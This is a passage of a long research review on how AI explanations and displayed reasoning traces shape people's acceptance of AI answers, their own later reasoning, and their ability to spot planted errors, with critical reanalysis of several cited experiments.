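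On these puzzles, then, the AI's answer improved accuracy and the explanation added only confidence. The order of the steps may have contributed to this, because participants had already decided twice when the explanation appeared. Some of the extra confidence could have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, which the experiment could have tested with a group that got a third look but no explanation. The larger puzzle experiment had no such sequence, and its results were similar. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in all the groups that saw an AI answer, whatever came with it. On the LSAT questions, by contrast, people scored 24 points higher with ChatGPT's answer and explanation than with its answer alone.

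Two larger projects found that access to AI had striking effects, and people often cite such findings as evidence that AI weakens independent thought. Neither project compared answers that came with an explanation to answers that didn't.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and deliberation. Their 1,372 participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult a version of ChatGPT with hidden instructions to give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting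 wrong one.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong gave its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Participants consulted the AI on only about half of the puzzles, so if its presence made no difference on the others, accuracy fell by roughly 27 points on the puzzles where they did consult it.

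The AI gave a "short explanatory rationale" with every answer, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from the explanation. This also matters for the idea of surrender, because participants count as having followed the AI whether they copied its answer without reading anything or read the rationale and found it convincing. Those who were convinced by the rationale did scrutinise the answer, though not well enough.

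In another experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Among people who consulted the AI when it was wrong, these participants rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. Many people could evidently catch the error when they had a reason to try, although the experiment does not show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments demonstrated the phenomenon cleanly but did not fully describe how people use AI in everyday life.

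Most acceptance experiments leave out the option of declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) included it in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about obscure details in films and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it. In a later experiment, where the AI's suggestion appeared automatically, they declined 35% without AI and 1% with it.

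With no money at stake, people with access to the AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, they were also more confident, at 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6. Offering 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made people ask for the AI's advice less often and answer more accurately, but it did little to restore people's willingness to answer "I don't know".

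These participants saw almost no reasoning. In four of the five experiments, the suggestions were fixed texts of one or two sentences that stated an answer and usually added some detail. One claims that a character in *Joseph: King of Dreams* has a pet falcon that she often looks after. Another describes a football kit down to its black trim. The closest thing to a reason is a remark that green is a natural colour for turtles. So an AI can nearly eliminate "I don't know" responses without giving reasons for its answers.

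The added details may still have made the answers more believable. Kim and colleagues count supporting details as an explanation, and by that broader definition most of the film suggestions included one. Marcoccia and colleagues would have needed a group that saw only the words "a falcon" to find out whether the details mattered.

### Refusals that may not be independent

A participant can reject the AI's answer and still consider only the factors that the AI raised, like the loan officer who never asked about savings. All these experiments would count that participant as uninfluenced by the AI.

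Accepted answers are also ambiguous, because a participant who agrees with the AI may have worked out the same answer alone. If experimenters ask for an answer before showing the AI's, they can see who already agreed, but they still can't tell what someone who kept their first answer took from the explanation.

Some other measures may capture effects that acceptance counts miss. Kim and colleagues found that people who saw explanations were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, perhaps because they had stopped looking for other possibilities, or because the explanation had already told them what they wanted to know. In the small puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people became more confident in their answers after the explanation, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

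Even when explanations seem to work, as in the LSAT experiment, counting corrected errors doesn't show how people reasoned. Students who read ChatGPT's explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors. Some may have noticed a flaw in the argument and then solved the question themselves. Others may have relied on ChatGPT's interpretation of the passage and disagreed only with its final step. The second group would have replaced much of their own reasoning with ChatGPT's, but both groups' corrections count equally as productive overrides.

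## Experiments that test the reader's own reasoning

Experimenters who want to see how people reason have to collect something that the AI did not supply. Some take the AI away and test what people can do alone, or ask them how much each fact should count. Others give people a fact that the AI lacks, or have them write down why they accepted or refused its advice. These experiments give fairly good evidence that explanations can change how people weigh information, even after the explanations are removed. None was designed to follow people who had refused the AI's answer, though one comes close.

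### Right answers with wrong reasons

An AI's answer and its explanation normally support the same conclusion, so it is hard to tell which of them changed a reader's mind. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, separated their effects by keeping every answer right and making some of the explanations wrong. The 160 participants had to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart, a subject few people know much about.

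Participants read a short description of each style and classified six photographs without help. They then classified twelve more under one of four randomly assigned conditions: no help, the AI's answer alone, the answer with a correct explanation, or the answer with an incorrect explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations, each at most three sentences long. The incorrect ones described features of a different style, and the researchers avoided any feature that participants could rule out by looking at the photograph. Finally, participants classified six new photographs without help and explained in their own words what characterises each style.

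| Help with the twelve photographs | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for explaining the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The results don't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task themselves. People who had read incorrect explanations did about as well on the final test as people who had seen only answers, and better than people who had never had the AI. Seeing twelve correctly labelled photographs probably helped, whatever text accompanied them. People who had read incorrect explanations did score 9 points lower than those who had read correct ones, but that is only about half a photograph per person on a six-photograph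 test, and it could be due to chance (*p* = .085).

The paper also reports that accuracy in this group fell by 22.7 points once the AI was gone. But it fell by almost as much, 22.5 points, among people who had seen only answers, since anyone who loses an adviser that is always right will do worse.

ChatGPT scored the participants' own written explanations of the styles, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters. People who had read incorrect AI explanations classified new buildings about as well as people who had seen only the AI's answers, but their own explanations scored 7.8 points lower, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = .046). The evidence is still thin, because their scores were not significantly lower than those of people who had read correct explanations or had no AI, and correct explanations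 did not improve scores over answers alone.

The AI was always right, so people's accuracy with its help is also the rate at which they accepted its answers. People who read incorrect explanations rejected 14% of the answers, compared with 12% for those who saw no explanation and 7.5% for those who read correct ones. The test therefore mostly shows what happens when people accept a correct answer along with a bad reason for it.

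### Weights that outlast the explanation

An explanation can also teach a reader how much weight to give a particular fact. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured this in two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned*, using feature-importance scores rather than prose as the explanations.

In the first, 607 laypeople acted as investors. Each could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. Investors who lent doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it all otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay, and the investors saw ten facts about each, including ratings of competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

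The investors judged 10 borrowers without help and then 20 others with an AI's prediction of whether each would repay. One group also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait had contributed to the prediction. Everyone then judged the first 10 borrowers again without the AI, and nobody told them that these were the same people. The investors received no feedback, so they couldn't learn from their results.

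The researchers used the pattern of loans to estimate how much weight investors gave each trait at each stage. Investors who had seen only predictions weighted the traits much as they had at the start. Those who had seen the bars gave competitiveness about two and a half times its original weight, and patience about one and a half times. Both changes were in the direction the bars had shown, with competitiveness counting against a borrower and patience counting in the borrower's favour. Both lasted after the bars were no longer shown.

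The result for agreeableness was different. Investors had relied on it more than on any other trait, but the bars showed that it hardly affected the AI's prediction. Investors cut the weight they gave it by 45% while they could see the bars, but went back to their original view once the bars disappeared.

The second experiment tested whether experience makes a difference. Using sliders, 153 professionals from the German real-estate industry stated how much an apartment's location, a balcony and the local share of Green voters add to its price per square metre. They then priced eight apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. Some did this alone, some saw an AI's predicted price, and some also saw how many euros each feature had contributed to the prediction. Afterwards they set the sliders again.

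Professionals who had seen the contributions changed their stated values by an average of 299 euros, compared with about 166 euros in both of the other groups. The smaller change probably reflects the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice. When professionals were confident of a value beforehand, they followed the AI's figure about three times as closely if it pointed the same way as their own. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but someone who knows a market well may have good reason to distrust an AI that contradicts a firm belief about it.

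Finally, each professional priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. They had no help, and the AI had shown them nothing about Chemnitz. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the AI had added about 650 euros for a high share of Green voters and subtracted about 610 for a low one.

| Help with the Frankfurt and Cologne apartments | Chemnitz price, few Green voters | Chemnitz price, many Green voters | Difference |
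|---|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 | +€479 |
| Predicted price | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| Predicted price and contributions | €3,140 | €6,092 | +€2,952 |

Professionals who had seen the contributions applied what they had learned to a city where it may not apply, and the gap between their prices was more than twice as large as the gap the AI had shown them. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because each person priced only one apartment and the result for districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant. The professionals' estimates were no further from the real prices than anyone else's, so the experiment shows that their reasoning changed but not that the change did harm.

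It is less clear whether prose does the same. Readers can see from a bar or a figure in euros how much a fact should count, but from a chatbot's paragraph they usually learn only that it matters. A paragraph can, however, give a cause. In the firefighter experiments, students who had explained the link between risk-taking and success held on to their belief in it most firmly. Readers may likewise hold on to "Green voters tend to live in sought-after districts" more firmly than to "+652".

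### Overruling the AI with its own reasons

The investment experiment also contains the closest match to a loan officer who rejects the AI's advice but keeps its reasons. When the AI predicted that a borrower would repay despite being among the most competitive, investors who saw only the prediction overruled it 21.2% of the time, compared with 46.5% for investors who also saw the bars. For all other borrowers, the two groups overruled favourable predictions at similar rates (19.4% and 23.0%).

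The bars had marked competitiveness as a bad sign, and investors took that as a reason to reject favourable predictions. But those predictions already took the borrower's competitiveness into account, and were favourable because other traits outweighed it. Investors who rejected them were in effect counting the trait twice. Investors who saw the bars made the right decision in 53.5% of these cases, compared with 78.9% for those who hadn't seen them.

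These refusals were closer to dependence on the AI than to healthy independence, though someone who looked only at acceptance might miss this. Suppose a bank's AI recommends approving a loan despite two late payments, which it lists among the points against. An officer who refuses the loan because of that list has overruled the AI, but for a reason that came from its explanation and that the recommendation had already taken into account.

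The effect persisted after investors stopped seeing the bars. When they judged the first 10 borrowers again, those who had seen the bars lent to the most competitive borrowers 44.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% in the other group. The groups hardly differed on the remaining borrowers. Overall, investors who had seen the bars made the right decision 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% in the other group. Both groups had started at about 60%.

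People had distrusted highly competitive borrowers from the start, and the bars strengthened that prejudice. These later results also pool everyone who saw the bars, including investors who had followed the AI. They show that the explanation had a lasting effect on the group, but not whether the people who overruled the AI kept the reason it gave.

### Knowledge that the AI lacked

If an explanation leads readers to give more weight to the facts it mentions, they may also give less weight to the facts it leaves out. Chen and colleagues interpret their hiring experiment this way. Participants received a rating of personality fit that the AI lacked. The rating made all three groups more accurate, but people who read a brief version of the AI's reasoning gained 2.0 points less than people who read none, and those who read a long version gained 3.2 points less.

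The reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate before they received the rating, so a smaller gain from the rating does not necessarily mean they were less accurate in the end.

The paper's agreement figures help to settle whether that happened. Each decision was either to hire or not to hire, so when the reasoning moved someone from disagreeing with the AI to agreeing with it, one decision changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In the first half, the brief version raised agreement by 1.3 points (from 88.7% to 90.0%) and the long version raised it by 2.0 points (to 90.7%). Accuracy can't have risen by more than these amounts unless the text also helped people to reject the AI's mistakes.

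This explains at most 1.3 points of the 2.0-point gap in gains between the brief group and the group without reasoning, and at most 2.0 points of the long group's 3.2-point gap. The rest would be a real loss of accuracy in the second half, of 0.7 to 2.0 points with the brief version and 1.2 to 3.2 points with the long one. Chance differences between the groups could change these figures, but final accuracy probably did fall slightly.

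The paper's claim to have ruled out anchoring is only partly right. All three groups saw the recommendations, so anchoring on the recommendations alone can't explain why the groups differed. But the reasoning may have made the anchoring stronger.

The decisions that participants made before seeing each recommendation may not have been independent of the AI either. By the time the personality rating appeared, people in the reasoning groups had read 20 arguments that compared candidates on education and experience alone. They could have got into the habit of thinking in those terms even before they saw the AI's next recommendation. The paper's main results concern final decisions, but the experiment also recorded a first decision in every round. Comparing those first decisions across the groups would test whether reading the AI's reasons had changed how people judged candidates on their own.

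Participants read one-sided arguments in the style of a reasoning trace. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the original reasoning, which was too long to display. For the long version, the researchers prompted for "THREE alternative reasons that support the final decision", narrated as if someone were working it out in the moment. For the brief version, they ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide".

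The rewriting removed much of the self-checking and uncertainty that Chen and colleagues had thought might help readers. The AI worked from ten past hiring decisions that seemed inconsistent. Two candidates had identical scores for education and experience, but only one was hired. Among four candidates with equally good education, the one with the least experience got the job while two with more experience did not. The decisions had also depended on personality fit, which the AI had no information about. A trace that included its difficulty in reconciling these decisions might have warned an attentive reader that something important was missing.

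The experiment supports the narrower claim that a confident argument from the facts available to the AI makes people use their own extra fact a little less. One such argument affected agreement about as much as three did, which counts against the idea that readers are mainly impressed by the number of reasons.

### The reasons people write down

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) asked students in a data science course at an American university directly about their thinking, which a drop in accuracy can't show. The students had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal about a disputed teaching method. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, a second recommended an irrelevant source of data, a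 third misinterpreted possible results, and a fourth would have obscured the hypothesis with background material.

One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another group of 64 also had to write a reason for every decision. Those who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group, and they accepted sound suggestions about as often (86% and 81%). Writing reasons therefore helped students tell good suggestions from bad ones. It may have worked by making them think about their reasons, or just by making them spend longer on each suggestion. Being asked for reasons could also have made students suspect that something was wrong, although general suspicion should have lowered their acceptance of sound suggestions too.

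The researchers sorted all 256 reasons that students gave for their decisions on flawed suggestions. Only seven repeated the AI's explanation, and all seven were reasons for accepting the change of structure, on the grounds that it would improve the flow or make the text easier to read. Students accepted about 105 of the 256 flawed suggestions, so these seven make up roughly 7% of the reasons for accepting.

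That is probably an undercount of borrowed reasoning. Vague approval, such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding", was much more common and could easily have come from what the AI had said. A student can also adopt a reason without repeating its wording. One researcher did most of the sorting, and another might have sorted some cases differently.

The rejections are more interesting because rejecting a suggestion looks like a success whatever the student's reason. Twenty-four students objected that the invented theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. One asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" Eighteen of the 24 raised no other objection. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory or its references were wrong or doubtful, including one who had tried to verify the theory and thought the journal's name sounded made up.

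So 18 students made the right decision without showing any sign that they had noticed the fabrication. Some may have noticed and not said so. The others could have left the class believing that published research contradicts their position. Nobody had told them to discard that belief, so it might influence them at least as much as a retracted fact does. Asking them a week later about the evidence on each side of the debate would have shown whether it did.

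Students more often noticed other flaws, such as the faulty interpretation of results. Of those who rejected it, 22 identified the error in its logic and eight said only that they didn't need the addition. Some students seemed to give their rejections very little thought, entering "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion.

People's stated reasons also don't show where those reasons came from. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) sorted the reasons people gave for accepting or rejecting an AI agent's recommendations into practical, personal and AI-related ones. People mostly gave practical or personal reasons, and in one scenario more than 80% of those who rejected the recommendation cited practical factors. But a remark about cost, for example, would count as practical whether the person thought of it unaided or had just read it in the AI's message.

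Explanations appear more important when researchers ask people what they relied on. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants received an AI's verdict, explanation and level of certainty, and could also use separate evidence. When they did not use the evidence, they reported relying on the explanation in 59% of cases, the verdict in 48% and their own knowledge in 27%. They agreed with the AI in 64% of these cases, compared with 50% of the cases in which they used the evidence. The explanation may have replaced their own reasoning, but participants chose when to use the evidence and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the AI.

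Noticing an AI's influence does not remove it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment on personalised AI advice in which participants acknowledged that the AI had influenced them, but their rankings still changed. Self-reports are therefore a weak substitute for comparing readers with people who never saw the explanation.

### What a direct test would need

No known experiment directly tests what readers keep from an AI-written explanation after rejecting the AI's answer. Such a test would compare people who rejected an answer that came with an explanation to people who rejected the same answer without one, and then examine how both groups reason. Each study above lacks part of this design. Tao and colleagues examined rejections, but they showed all their students the AI's suggestions in the same form and did not test them afterward. Spitzer and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues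 tested people after the AI was removed, but never told them to disregard what it had said.

Reanalysing the refusals in old data would take little work but could mislead, because an explanation affects who refuses. With the most competitive borrowers, the bars more than doubled the share of favourable predictions that investors overruled. If the bars never prevented a refusal, they caused more than half of the refusals in that group. The explanation would then appear to strongly influence people who refuse, when in fact it had caused many of the refusals.

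A safer experiment would have the AI make a recommendation so plainly wrong that nearly everyone rejects it. Loan officers could judge simulated applicants whose outcomes follow a known formula, as in the hiring experiment. For half of the officers, the AI would also justify its recommendation with a factor that the formula ignores, such as time in the current job. All the officers would then judge 20 new applicants without the AI. If those who had read the justification gave job tenure more weight than the others did, that change could not be useful learning, because tenure doesn't affect the outcome.

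Another group should read a text that mentions job tenure without arguing from it, because otherwise any effect might come from the mere mention of tenure. Johnson and Seifert used a similar control in their warehouse experiments. The officers should also receive one relevant fact that the AI lacked and list the factors they considered, so that the experimenter can distinguish replacement from narrowing. It would also help to ask them how much they trust their own judgment. A study by von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) investigated whether explanations affect people's confidence in their own ability to do a task, and so whether they delegate it to the AI.

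The test would need more people than most earlier ones. In the architecture experiment, the difference in final accuracy between people who had read correct and incorrect explanations was about 0.4 standard deviations. With 40 people in each group, that was too small to distinguish from chance. An experimenter needs about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If the recommendations were plausible and only one officer in five refused them, the same analysis would need about 500 officers per group, and the problem of who refuses would return.

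If a recommendation is plainly wrong, officers may see the mistake at once and not read the AI's reasons, in which case the experiment would underestimate the effect of a good argument for a wrong answer. A second version could use a believable recommendation and tell officers only after they finish reading that the AI had used another applicant's file.

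## Experiments on displayed chains of thought

Most explanations in the experiments described so far were short texts or displays designed for a reader. A raw reasoning trace is usually longer and messier, with doubts and false starts left in. In principle, someone could check it as a teacher checks a pupil's working and find the line where the reasoning goes wrong.

Separate experiments have tested whether a displayed chain of thought helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, whether readers notice errors in it, and whether they can identify which of its steps affected the rest. Participants mostly made their judgments while they could still see the chain of thought, so the results are more relevant to overreliance than to what readers retain afterwards.

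### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Palod and colleagues tested the idea most directly. They paid high-school graduates 25 cents for each correct judgment of DeepSeek R1's answers. Some groups saw the answer alone, the full trace, a summary of the trace, or a one-sided argument for the answer. Another group read a two-sided text explaining why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

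The table compares all five groups by how often they accepted right and wrong answers and how many of their judgments were correct.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
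| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Two-sided text | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

The abstract calls traces persuasive but uninformative and describes the two-sided text as the only explanation that helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table supports neither claim. People who saw the trace made as many correct judgments as people who saw the two-sided text, and the summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The trace group accepted wrong answers more often than the two-sided group (54% versus 47%), but no more often than people who saw no explanation.

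All the statistical tests compare another group with the two-sided group, so none compares people who saw the trace with people who saw only the answer. A rough calculation from the table suggests that the trace group's 7.4-point advantage in accuracy has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +17. The difference in acceptance of wrong answers is close to zero, with a margin of about 14 points either way. This calculation treats each person's eight judgments as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The best guess from this experiment is that traces helped, but the evidence for that is weak, and the evidence that they only persuaded people is no stronger.

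The summary group's results matter most for users of Claude and Gemini. This group was between the trace group and the answer-only group in accuracy, but the groups were too small to tell whether it differed from either.

Participants rated whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, and these ratings are better evidence of persuasion. The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate how often people accepted answers in each case.

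| Text and rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Trace, not helpful | 53% | 22% |
| Two-sided text, helpful | 73% | 45% |
| Two-sided text, not helpful | 52% | 50% |

Readers accepted an answer almost regardless of whether it was right if the trace made sense to them, but became suspicious if it didn't, and the answers they doubted tended to be wrong. This could explain how a trace can improve judgment overall while still misleading people who feel they have understood it. However, readers rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

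Participants also said before each judgment whether they could solve the problem themselves. When they said they couldn't, 58.9% of their judgments were correct with the trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, 63.6% were correct with the trace and 80.0% with the answer alone. A long, fluent trace might lead a knowledgeable reader to abandon a correct judgment, but the second comparison includes only a few dozen judgments per group.

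### Arguments on both sides

People who read the two-sided text accepted 57.3% of the AI's answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were right. Ideally, an explanation meant to help someone check an AI should have this effect.

The evidence that two-sided text helps people judge an AI's answers is mixed. Palod and colleagues used a regression that allows for differences between participants and between questions. They found that people who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of a correct judgment than people who read the two-sided text (*p* = .032). When the AI was wrong, the odds of accepting its answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided argument as with the two-sided text (*p* = .017). But in the paper's simpler comparisons of the same groups, the confidence intervals for both differences include zero. The researchers also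 ran 15 tests of this kind and mention no correction for multiple testing.

One of their examples suggests how such a text might work. R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and DeepSeek V3 then wrote the case for and against the answer. The case against it lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as mishandling a substitution or forgetting a factor of one half, but doesn't show that R1 made any of them. A reader might notice that these objections are hypothetical and be reassured. When R1 is wrong, the case against its answer can include a real error if V3 finds one. Otherwise, the reader gets two plausible arguments and little way to choose between them.

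### Finding planted errors

Researchers who study whether readers notice errors in a trace usually plant the errors themselves, because they then know exactly where each one is.

Lim and colleagues recruited 50 students from classes at their university. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, factual reasoning and logic in six formats, and the researchers kept the 27 problems that it solved correctly in all six. They planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Students marked the step where they thought the reasoning went wrong, or answered that there was no error or that they couldn't tell.

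The table shows the share of students who flagged a flawed solution, the share who flagged a correct one, and how often students who picked out a step in a flawed solution chose the step with the error. "Couldn't tell" counts as flagging. The last column shows the share of students who found each format most helpful overall. The remaining 10% had no preference.

| Format | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Right step chosen | Most helpful |
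|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96% (25 of 26) | 13% (3 of 24) | 60% (15 of 25) | 6% |
| Single chain of steps | 92% (22 of 24) | 8% (2 of 26) | 95% (21 of 22) | 22% |
| Several chains and a vote | 93% (43 of 46) | 13% (13 of 104) | 73% (30 of 41) | 0% |
| Plan, then execution | 96% (23 of 24) | 19% (5 of 26) | 57% (12 of 21) | 26% |
| List of subproblems | 92% (24 of 26) | 21% (5 of 24) | 90% (19 of 21) | 22% |
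| Filled-in template | 96% (26 of 27) | 17% (4 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 14% |

Lim and colleagues emphasise that students liked plans and lists of subproblems but raised more false alarms with them. There were too few false alarms to support a firm conclusion, since the largest difference, between 8% and 21%, is two students compared with five. Students were also better at locating the error in a single chain than in a plan, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance. But each format had its own wording, so the planted errors could not be identical, and those in the single chains may have been easier to find.

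Students flagged over 90% of the flawed solutions in every format, which is encouraging but not surprising. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and a university student could solve many of the problems alone and so spot a wrong solution without relying on the trace.

The students also rated how likely they would be to check each solution before using it for a real decision, on a scale where 1 meant they would definitely check. The direct answer averaged 1.84, and the other formats averaged between 2.30 and 2.64. The students intended to check in every case, but less firmly when they could see more of the reasoning. A displayed chain makes a solution easier to check, but if the students did as they said, it would also lead them to check less often.

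Readers did much worse when the subject was moral judgment. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers one case each. Each case had a picture and a sentence describing a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the original chains. The researchers left some unchanged and altered one important step in the others by removing it (omission), making it contradict the rest (contradiction) or adding a detail that was not in the picture or the text (hallucination).

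When asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, readers flagged 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the hallucinations and 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the chains without errors, so they flagged omissions only about 24 points more often than error-free reasoning. Chatbot users, who aren't asked whether there is an error, would probably notice fewer.

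Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but to catch an omission they have to notice that something is absent. Six AI models given the same task also did worst on omissions, finding between 30% and 68% of them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have found the missing step too obvious to need stating. A reader who fills in a reasonable premise hasn't necessarily failed.

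Still, omissions matter because they are common. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 check unedited chains from the same six models, it found omissions in roughly 56–68% of the chains, depending on the model. Summaries of traces leave things out by design, as the tidied reasoning in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment did, so companies that show summaries may be exposing readers to more omissions, the flaw readers are worst at spotting.

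### What readers respond to instead

Park and colleagues showed each situation with both possible verdicts, one matching the majority view of the people who had labelled it and the other contradicting that view. The share of readers who reported an error depended heavily on which verdict they saw.

| Reasoning | Flagged when the verdict matched the label | Flagged when it contradicted the label |
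|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

An unpopular verdict mainly made people more ready to object. They reported more errors of every kind, including errors that weren't there, but were not clearly better at telling flawed chains from clean ones. For contradictions, for example, the gap between flawed and clean chains was 51 points with the popular verdict and 55 with the unpopular one.

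This is partly reasonable, because if a conclusion seems wrong, the argument for it is probably flawed, even if the reader can't say how. For someone whose job is to check an AI, it is more worrying that 45% of readers let a contradiction pass when the AI reached a verdict most people would share. Spillner and colleagues also found that people decided faster when the AI agreed with them.

The paper gives more prominence to the correlation between readers' agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, both rated on seven-point scales (*r* = 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Both ratings were lower among people who reported an error, with correlations of −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust. Everyone answered the three questions in the same order, starting with whether there was an error. Someone who had just reported one may have felt obliged to give a low trust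 rating, so these figures are weaker evidence about the effect of agreement than the table.

Readers who missed a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for chains without planted errors, while those who caught one gave it 1.99. Readers were about twice as likely to miss an error and report high agreement or trust when the error was an omission (27.5%) as when it was a contradiction (14.5%) or a hallucination (13.0%).

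The researchers also rewrote each chain in a hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("clearly", "without doubt") tone. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, but their agreement and trust hardly changed.

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes readers scrutinize the reasoning less. But these percentages evidently include the clean chains, because readers flagged about 58% of the flawed ones on average. Some of the drop in flagging could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. The drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording did lead readers to miss some real errors.

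Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, ran an online experiment in which 68 people checked factual claims with the help of an AI's reasoning. The reasoning was either correct or incorrect, and it came with a signal of certainty, a signal of uncertainty or neither. Signals of certainty increased people's trust, their confidence in their decisions and their use of the AI's advice, while signals of uncertainty reduced all three.

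In the moral experiment, by contrast, confident wording did not change trust. This may be because people have their own views about moral questions, whereas they may know nothing about an obscure fact and have to rely on how sure the AI seems. Relying on the AI's apparent confidence is sensible if it sounds certain only when it is likely to be right, but harmful if it always sounds certain.

Correct reasoning also increased trust and use of the advice in the fact-checking experiment, so readers responded to its content. They said they used the reasoning mainly to check the AI's output and decide how much to trust it. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay or only on request, although an experiment with 68 people could easily miss a modest difference.

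### Which steps affected the model

Readers of a trace sometimes want to know whether a line influenced the AI's answer, as well as whether it is true. A loan officer, for example, might want to know whether the sentence about late payments affected the AI's recommendation. This is a question of faithfulness, and it depends on how the model used its own text.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning affected a later one, then tested whether people could guess them. They split traces by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 into sentences and chose one as the target. They then deleted a single earlier sentence and had the model write the target again with everything else unchanged. They switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words so that only the deletion could make a difference.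 If the new sentence meant something different from the original, the deleted sentence had affected the target.

In symbols, let *q* be the problem and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the sentences of the trace. Let *M* be the sentence that the model writes next, given some text. Then sentence *c* affects sentence *t* if

*M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≠ *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*꜀)

where ≠ means a difference in meaning rather than in wording. Another AI model rated how similar the two versions were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of the comparisons by hand and agreed with all of them.

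Eighty university graduates then answered 50 multiple-choice questions based on these measurements. Each question showed part of a trace, a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had affected the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best participant got 48%. Participants did no better if they took longer over a question, had a scientific background or often used AI.

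One question concerned a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint made no difference, though it is an obvious choice.

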